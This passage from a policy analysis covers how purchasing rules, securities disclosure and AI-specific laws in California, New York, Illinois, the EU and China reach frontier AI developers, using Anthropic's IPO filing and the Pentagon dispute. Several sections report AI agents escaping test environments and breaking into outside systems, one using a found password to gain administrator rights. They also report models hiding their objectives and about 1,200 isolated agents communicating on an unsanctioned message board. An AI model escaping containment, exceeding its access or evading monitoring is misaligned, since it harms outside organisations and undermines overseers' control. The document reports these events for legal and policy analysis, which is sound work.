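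Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and both sell to the military. If they had obeyed Hegseth's order to contractors literally, Anthropic would have lost the computers it needs to train and run Claude. The government's lawyers gave the § 3252 designation a far narrower meaning in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, they said that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

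The announcement therefore frightened customers whom the law did not cover. Mayer Brown (2026) warned in March that government customers, or the main contractors above them, might tell defence contractors not to use Anthropic's products. A subcontractor given that instruction is unlikely to argue about the limits of § 3252.

Lin ruled that § 3252 gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic. The 2024 survey had predicted that this kind of step would survive in court. A president who relied on general purchasing powers would make a different legal argument, which no court has considered.

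### Who can avoid the conditions

A developer can avoid purchasing conditions by not selling to the government. This would have cost Anthropic about 0.15% of its revenue, provided its contractors and cloud hosts could still do business with it. A laboratory that sells nothing yet, or a company such as Meta that earns nearly all its money from advertising, would lose even less.

In the worked example on foreign cloud customers, the four developers with Pentagon agreements used about 56% of frontier computing. A clause that applied to a company's whole business, such as the survey's ban on releasing unreviewed models, could in principle cover all of that computing. The current terms apply only to the models and services that the government or its contractors use, which probably account for less than 1% of the total.

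American purchasing conditions mostly don't reach developers abroad, and stricter rules can reduce that reach further. GSA's March draft would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-American companies, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* notes. Such a ban might protect government data, but it would not help officials learn what DeepSeek or Mistral is building. The June version replaces the ban with a preference for models from American companies.

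Other governments can set conditions on what they buy. In Europe, experts working with the European Commission have written model clauses for public buyers of AI, but buyers do not have to use them. A clause in a French contract would bind Mistral only if it chose to sign that contract.

Purchase conditions can fail to reach the developer of an open-weight model even when the American government itself uses the model. An agency can download Meta's Llama for free, so there is no sales contract in which Meta could accept conditions. If the agency hires a company to install and run Llama, that company can sign GSA's clause and protect the data, but it cannot promise anything about how Meta trained the model. OMB could bar agencies from using a free model unless the developer provides certain documents, but the developer would lose no revenue by withholding them.

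### Whether government terms spread to the wider market

Supporters of purchasing conditions can point to the Energy Star standard. In 1993 President Clinton told agencies to buy computers that met it, and manufacturers soon put energy-saving features in most of the computers they sold, because building one kind for all customers was cheaper than building two. Something similar could happen with AI if, for example, the government required test results that a developer could reuse when selling to banks and hospitals.

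But software is easier to split into versions. Anthropic made Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security customers, with different safeguards and usage terms. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude refused some of its requests, Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners on a fix for that use, and other customers' terms could stay the same. Terms on how a customer may use a model are the easiest to keep separate. Conditions on how a developer trains its models would be more likely to spread to commercial versions, since the government and commercial versions largely share their training, but the current instruments include hardly any such conditions.

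The evidence is better that purchasing terms spread from one supplier to another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. GSA's March draft also repeated the "any lawful" wording from the Pentagon's January memorandum. GSA's retreat in June shows that sellers can resist a term when they object together, but resisting is harder for one supplier negotiating privately.

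These terms reduced developers' control over how customers use their models. The same power could support safety testing, but so far the government has used it more forcefully to get unrestricted use and politically neutral answers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position on military grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Anthropic offered to help it do, but a weaker reason to order other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

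CCIA, a technology trade association, argues that the appeals ruling leaves commercial companies uncertain about selling to the national security agencies. If a company stays away, the government loses a supplier and the chance to test that company's models. Frequent policy changes add to the problem. The Pentagon approved Claude at high security levels with the two restrictions in place, then treated the same restrictions as a security risk. A developer deciding whether to build its testing programme around federal terms has to consider that the next Secretary may want the opposite.

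## Disclosure duties under securities law

A developer that avoids government contracts still comes under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, if it raises money by selling shares to the public. Anthropic became subject to the SEC's full reporting rules in November 2026, when it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering to date, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The rules require it to tell investors about its business and its risks, but they don't restrict what it trains or releases.

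### What brings a company under the rules

Any one of three facts is enough:

- The company offers shares to the public. It must first file a registration statement with the SEC, including a prospectus that describes the business and its risks.
- An American stock exchange lists its shares.
- It has more than $10 million in assets, and at least 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors, own one class of its shares.

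The shareholder count rarely forces a company to register, because staff who received shares as pay don't count and a fund that pools money from hundreds of people normally counts as one holder.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1 and published the statement on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). A company need not publish its drafts until 15 days before it starts pitching to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*), so SEC staff had Anthropic's draft for almost five months before the public saw anything. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the registration effective on November 18, and trading was due to begin the next day.

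A registered company files annual and quarterly reports. It also files a current report, usually within four business days of any event on a fixed list, such as a bankruptcy, the departure of the chief executive or a serious cyberattack. The list does not include the discovery of a dangerous capability in testing. Newly listed companies get 90 days after the end of the year to file an annual report, so Anthropic's first is due by March 31, 2027.

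The anti-fraud rules are separate and much wider. They forbid lies and misleading half-truths in any sale of securities, including private sales. In 2018 the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which never listed its shares, with deceiving private investors out of more than $700 million. OpenAI would break the same rules if it misled a fund buying its shares. But a private company can mostly keep quiet. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

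### What counts as material

Most of these duties cover only material facts, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For uncertain events, courts use the Supreme Court's test from *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), under which materiality depends on the probability of the event and its expected size compared with the company as a whole. Basic, a manufacturer, had falsely told the public it was not in merger talks, and shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher merger price.

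Courts weigh an event's probability and size without calculating an expected loss, but they measure size by the harm to the company rather than to the public. For example, suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $10 billion a year. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. A large technology company's shares often move by more than that in a day.

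The materiality test is a poor fit for human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Judged by probability times magnitude, hardly anything could be more material. But selling the shares doesn't make an investor any safer, so the price has little reason to move.

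Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the prospectus covers AI's dangers only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on harm to everyone else. Anthropic already has a weak duty of this kind. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and it must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue over how it strikes that balance, and Chakravorti finds that its reports describe effort more than results.

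### Which developers report to investors

The table sorts developers by ownership in December 2026. Its shares come from the computing estimates in the earlier example of foreign cloud customers.

| Ownership | Developers | Share of frontier computing | What US securities law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in the United States | Anthropic, Meta | 24% | Regular reports on the developer itself |
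| Owned by a company listed there | Google DeepMind (Alphabet), xAI (SpaceX) | 24% | Regular reports on the parent |
| Private, preparing an offering | OpenAI | 19% | Honesty when it sells shares |
| Chinese, with mixed ownership | Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot | 33% together | Reports from Alibaba, little or nothing from the rest |
| Private, European | Mistral | Not counted | Honesty when it sells shares in the United States |
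| State-backed | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Not counted | Nothing |

About 48% of frontier computing therefore belongs to companies that report to the SEC or have a parent that does. At the start of 2026, when only Alphabet and Meta were in this group, the share was 28% on the same estimates. SpaceX went public in June and Anthropic in November. If OpenAI follows, the share will reach 67% and the group will include all five leading American developers.

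OpenAI's position is hard to establish because outsiders cannot see a confidential filing. In June, Axios expected OpenAI's registration statement to become public before Anthropic priced its shares. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms working on OpenAI's offering. The public still learns about OpenAI's finances through newspaper leaks, which suggests that the company has not yet published a registration statement.

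Of the Chinese companies, Alibaba is listed in both New York and Hong Kong and files annual reports with the SEC under lighter rules for foreign companies. Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax report to the Hong Kong exchange. Zhipu also has money from Chinese state funds. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are private.

### What Anthropic told investors

On November 2, Anthropic amended its filing to add third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing puts the company's spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitment to Google's cloud grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week after the first version. These figures show how much computing Anthropic plans to buy, which no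 chip or cloud rule requires an American developer to report, but they don't show what it will use the computing for.

The amendment also adds a warning that Anthropic expects it "may imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A regulator worried about AI speeding up the development of its successors would want to know this, but Anthropic disclosed it because investors might care.

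The October version, which the amendment mostly updates, is more specific about models than company filings usually are:

- **Control.** Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour could introduce flaws into its systems or into the training of future models. Its models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline.
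- **Incidents.** Four models got into outside computer systems during security tests because a partner's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet, Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator rights on another organisation's system.
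- **Delay.** Anthropic put off the main training of a frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It named neither the model nor the date.
- **Weapons.** Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and its safeguards "are incomplete", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).
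- **Government.** Nolan reports a warning that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay purchases.

Anthropic chose what to include in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and nobody outside the company had to agree with those choices. The cover carries the standard statement that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff read drafts and ask questions but don't test models.

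The prospectus's wording also appears milder than what some staff believe. According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10%. In the prospectus, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and elsewhere about such risks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the AI laboratories, concludes that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. An investor suing over the difference would have to show that the milder sentence was misleading, which is difficult when it gives no probability.

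Shareholders also have little power to act on what they learn. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust elects most of the board. Unhappy investors can sell or sue, but they can't replace management.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

In their annual reports, the older listed companies treat AI mainly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and damaged reputation. Microsoft warns of flawed algorithms and biased data. Meta lists harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination and copyright claims among the risks of its AI. Google's chatbot and Microsoft's office software reach far more people than Claude does, so exposure doesn't explain the difference in detail.

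Size partly explains why Anthropic disclosed more than Alphabet. A safety failure that cost $500 million would be about 3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and less than 0.5% of Alphabet's, so Alphabet's lawyers could reasonably leave out an incident at Google DeepMind that Anthropic's would feel obliged to include. The same may now apply to xAI, whose problems have to be material to a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Anthropic also had its own reasons to disclose more, since its reputation rests partly on candour about risk.

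Listed companies sometimes disclose information about their private partners. Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses cut its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter ending in September 2025, and analysts used that figure to calculate that OpenAI had lost around $12 billion. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, notes that a competitor's filing, evidently SpaceX's, disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract while Anthropic was still private.

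### The October intrusion

On October 26, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the Washington Post reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents got in through business software Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off access the same day. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) relays the company's statement that the agents did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

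An SEC rule adopted in 2023 covers such events at listed companies. Suppose the same thing happened to Anthropic in February 2027.

1. **Was it a cybersecurity incident?** The rule covers unauthorised access to systems a company owns or uses, so another firm's software counts. Anthropic said that Cathedral broke the rules of its bug-bounty scheme, which pays outsiders to find flaws, while Cathedral said it followed research standards, Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports. If Cathedral had kept to the scheme, the access would arguably have been authorised and the rule would not apply.
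2. **Was it material?** On Anthropic's account, probably not. The cost was small for a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue. The best argument for materiality is that the Slack messages may have included plans for unreleased models. Stolen weights would almost certainly be material, because a buyer could run the model without paying Anthropic.
3. **When would the report be due?** The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers it, although it has to decide without unreasonable delay. A decision on Monday, March 1 would mean a filing by Friday, March 5.
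4. **Who would get it?** Everyone, through the SEC's website. The Attorney General can postpone publication if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

In October, none of this applied because Anthropic's registration had not taken effect. Anthropic had a different duty, because a company is liable if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission on the day it takes effect, even if the mistake was honest. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had until November 18 to decide whether warnings about possible breaches needed to mention an actual breach.

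Companies have faced lawsuits and SEC penalties over misleading risk disclosures. In 2018 Alphabet found a flaw that had exposed data on its Google+ network, but told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet settled for $350 million. In 2024 the software company Unisys paid the SEC $4 million for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew hackers had already broken in.

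The 2023 rule also puts the duty to report on the victim. When Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during testing, those organisations would have had to report the incident only if they were listed and the harm was material to their own business. The developer would have to report only if the consequences, such as a lawsuit or lost customers, were material to the developer. Laws written for AI developers set separate deadlines for reporting safety incidents.

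### False claims, predictions and boilerplate

The SEC has brought several cases over false statements about AI, nearly all against companies that overstated their use of it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over claims about AI they weren't using as described. In 2025 the SEC and prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by promising automated purchases that workers in the Philippines were completing by hand. The same law would cover a developer that hid a known danger from investors, but the SEC would have to prove that the danger mattered to those investors. It also has few staff who could judge a safety evaluation.

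The SEC has no disclosure rule aimed at the dangers of AI models. Its 2023 proposal on AI concerned brokers and advisers who use software to steer clients, and it withdrew that proposal in June 2025. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its effects on their operations and customers. The SEC can ignore the advice, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, prefers the existing general rules to new ones for each technology. Even if the SEC adopted all the committee's recommendations, a developer would not have to publish test results.

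A 1995 law protects companies' predictions from private lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew they were false. The law excludes initial public offerings, so it didn't cover Anthropic's prospectus, though courts apply a similar doctrine. The law will cover predictions in Anthropic's later reports. Because each warning is a defence, companies have a reason to print long lists of them. Risks take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Speaking candidly elsewhere carries a risk, and Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

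Critics say the resulting disclosures are boilerplate that nobody reads. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Investors learn little about a company from a warning that most companies give. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate but adds that some parts still matter.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) offers evidence for both halves of that remark. It compares American companies' annual and quarterly reports with the previous versions. Companies that changed their wording later had worse share returns than those that repeated themselves, and changes to the risk section were especially informative. Investors were slow to notice these changes. The lesson for someone overseeing a developer is to compare each filing with the one before. Anthropic's sentence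 about accelerated research did not appear in the October version, so a reader who skipped the amendment, assuming it repeated that version, would have missed the most important new fact about its models.

### Staying private

A developer can avoid the reporting duties by raising money privately, and plenty of private money is available. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed and still had $131 billion of it. Staff who want cash can sell their shares to approved buyers. Until 2012, a company with 500 shareholders had to register, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public. Congress then raised the limit to 2,000 and stopped counting most employees toward it, so a large company can now stay private for as long as investors will fund it.

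Private companies must still give some information to their investors. A large fund can demand a laboratory's accounts and safety reports before it invests, and a company that pays staff heavily in shares must give them financial statements and a description of the risks. These documents are normally confidential, so a regulator would see them only after opening an investigation.

The cost of computing is the main pressure on developers to list their shares. Commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars are hard to finance without public markets, which is probably why OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares. The pressure is weakest on developers backed by a rich parent company or a government, and on those that need few chips, as DeepSeek has. The trigger therefore works best on the developers that spend the most outside money. A small private laboratory that matched their models a year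 later would have no duty under securities law to tell the public how it had done so.

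## Laws written for AI developers: compute, revenue and market triggers

A small private laboratory that sells no shares, exports no chips and has no government contract can still come under a law written for AI developers. California, New York and Illinois regulate companies mainly based on the size of the models they train. The European Union and China regulate companies that offer a model or service to people in their territory. These laws show how much an authority can learn and do under rules designed for AI developers.

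### The triggers and the duties

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The law defines this as a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. All these developers must publish basic facts about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

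The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures but covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Illinois copied much of both laws and added a yearly audit by an independent firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
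| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; summaries of risk tests at release; incident reports within 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same figures, with some activity in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; a statement of ownership | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same figures | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
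| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; above the line, evaluations, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Offering the mainland public a service that can influence public opinion | Security assessment and registration with the internet regulator | August 15, 2023 |

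The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it crosses 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The developer can then argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks that developers of such models must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Companies outside the EU need a representative there, and a lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request.

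China's rules have no size threshold. Their assessments mostly cover political and other banned content, so the regulator learns less from registration about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Companies that do not offer a service to the public are exempt.

The penalties differ widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York and Illinois can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's original maximum was $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

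California's and New York's penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers. A smaller company above the compute threshold must report incidents, but neither state can fine it under these laws for failing to do so.

### One developer under all five laws

Suppose a start-up in San Francisco earned $300 million in 2026 and will earn $900 million in 2027. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

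1. In February 2027 training begins. California's law applies at once, because it counts the computing a developer intends to use. The company must report critical incidents but needs no safety framework, since its 2026 revenue was too low. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it must also notify the Commission.
2. In June its staff start using the finished model. No state receives a summary of the risks, because only large developers owe one.
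3. In September customers across the United States get access. The company publishes the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses, but can leave out its risk tests. New York's law now applies too.
4. In December it starts selling in France. All the EU's duties now apply, including evaluations that it should have finished before the sale.
5. In January 2028 its 2027 revenue makes it a large developer in all three states. It must publish a framework, start sending summaries on internal use, and file ownership statements in New York and Illinois. Illinois's audit duty begins on March 31, 90 days after the company qualifies as large.
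6. China's rules never apply, because the company offers nothing to the public there.

For eleven months the company has trained, used or sold a model above every compute threshold, and no American state has been entitled to its test results.

### What each kind of trigger is good for

A compute trigger can apply before a model exists, because a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will pass 10²⁶ operations. An outsider who knows how many chips ran for how many days can roughly check that calculation. Because a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

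Revenue is easier to verify, since companies keep accounts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised $3 billion before it had anything to sell. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have been better suited to such a company. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that this version defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. Under the final version, a well-funded laboratory with no sales stays in the lighter tier.

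How well a trigger based on place works depends on how easily the activity can move. A developer in San Francisco could avoid New York's law by keeping its staff, computers and customers out of the state, though it would lose a lot of business. California's SB 53 has no trigger based on place. Four of the five leading American developers, or their parent companies, are headquartered in California, so the state rarely needs to argue that it can regulate them.

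Sale into a territory lets the EU regulate a company with no staff in Europe. The company can also stop selling there.

All five leading American developers, which account for 67% of frontier computing in the earlier example, are large enough to fall under the state laws' full duties, so these laws reach more widely than any borrowed trigger now in force. But the states can see and act on much less than that reach suggests. Officials receive documents that the developers wrote themselves, and none of the three laws lets a state test a model. The Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale, but Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety at the time.

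### The federal reports of 2023–2025

The federal government briefly had its own compute trigger. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information about industries important to defence. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

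The order covered a private American company training a model in the United States for its own use, a case that export, purchasing and securities rules miss. In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly and expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The order did not let the government stop a training run.

Critics doubted that Congress, in granting a power to survey defence suppliers, had meant to allow continuous supervision of AI companies. No court decided the question. The reporting duty ended when the order was revoked in January 2025, and BIS never finished its rule. A later President could try to restore the duty as long as Congress keeps the 1950 act in force, but the reports would again depend on who was President.

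### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what would trigger their main duties.

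- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as making the administration's current practice of reviewing models before release into law. A model that a company never released would not need that approval.
- **FRONTIER Act.** The duties would grow with the size of the developer, according to a July summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They include audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.
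- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so its trigger has to be what a company does internally, whether or not it sells anything. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties by acting in unintended ways. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

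None of the three is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, without waiting for a statute.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Google reported a similar incident in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). All three companies sell in Europe, so the incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers what a developer does before it releases a model.

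OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

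The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that calling an escaped agent "put into service" was "a bit of a stretch". A Commission official answered that the EU AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both comments and says the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

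Scannell's argument fits the wording of the exemption better. The clause on real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much either, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and these were accidents.

The rest of the Act gives the Commission a better argument. The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The notification rule supports this, because a developer may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a test incident in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. That report could be required only if some duties apply to testing.

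The outcome may depend on which models were involved. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. If Sol was already on sale in Europe by then, the exemption would give OpenAI little protection for that model.

If the Commission loses, a developer could run tests on any unreleased model without the AI Office being able to intervene. If it wins, its strongest remedies would still be poorly suited to unreleased models, because withdrawing a model from sale has no effect if it isn't for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

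California's law has no research exemption for companies, but the break-in probably wasn't a "critical safety incident" under it. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). One part instead covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. California could argue that this part applies, because the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether to report.

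Older laws avoid these difficulties. Axios reported that on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents. The agency did not have to show that either company had released the models. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Neither step lets an official check a model before the next accident, but an agency investigating an accident may learn more by using a general investigative power than a statute about products.

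### Gaps that remain

The state laws go furthest in regulating models that a company uses only in-house. Large developers must assess the risks of internal use and report on them, which neither securities law nor export law requires. But the reports are summaries, and California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule, while New York's regulator must agree to any change from quarterly reporting. The EU's model duties do not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights.

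Academic research is a smaller gap for now, because few universities can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. All three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a Pentagon contract could override some of a developer's duties in California.

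Small developers using methods that need little compute are harder to cover. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3, a useful model, took 2.79 million chip-hours. Even if every chip had run at its peak 16-bit speed, the run would have taken just under 10²⁵ operations, and real runs are much slower. V3 would therefore fall below the European line and far below the American one.

New York's original act partly addressed this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, V3's final training run would have cost about $5.6 million, so a distilled model that used as much computing would have been covered. The final act dropped the clause. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and might need another law. The EU is better prepared,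 because the Commission can designate a dangerous model regardless of how much computing was used to train it.

A company can also keep a product out of a territory. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. In 2026 the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. Withholding a product avoids the EU's and China's triggers but not SB 53's, which covers a developer from the moment training starts. How much a company loses by withholding a product depends on the market, and companies with few European customers are probably the most willing to do it.

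Congress could override the state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois passed its own law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In December 2025 the President ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but the order alone cannot cancel a state statute.

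The FRONTIER Act's sponsors said in July that they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. All three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

The states have also prepared for a federal system. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, and New York would still get a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal system only if it includes independent audits.

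## Testing the triggers together on six kinds of developer

The AI developer laws cover more frontier computing than any other trigger now in force, but they do little about Chinese developers, for whom chip and rental rules matter more. The table applies all seven triggers to six developers as of early December 2026. The last column includes AI laws in any country, and the others include only American law. The tracking column assumes Congress has passed the June text of the Chip Security Act.

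"Reached" means that the law applies to the developer or its suppliers and probably changes what the developer does or discloses. "Partly" means that the law covers only a small part of the developer's work, depends on a disputed reading, or is easy to get around.

| Developer | Chip licences | Chip tracking | Rented computing | Model exports | Government purchasing | Securities disclosure | AI developer laws |
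|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reached |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Reached | Reached |
| Moonshot | Partly | Partly | Reached | No | No | No | Partly |
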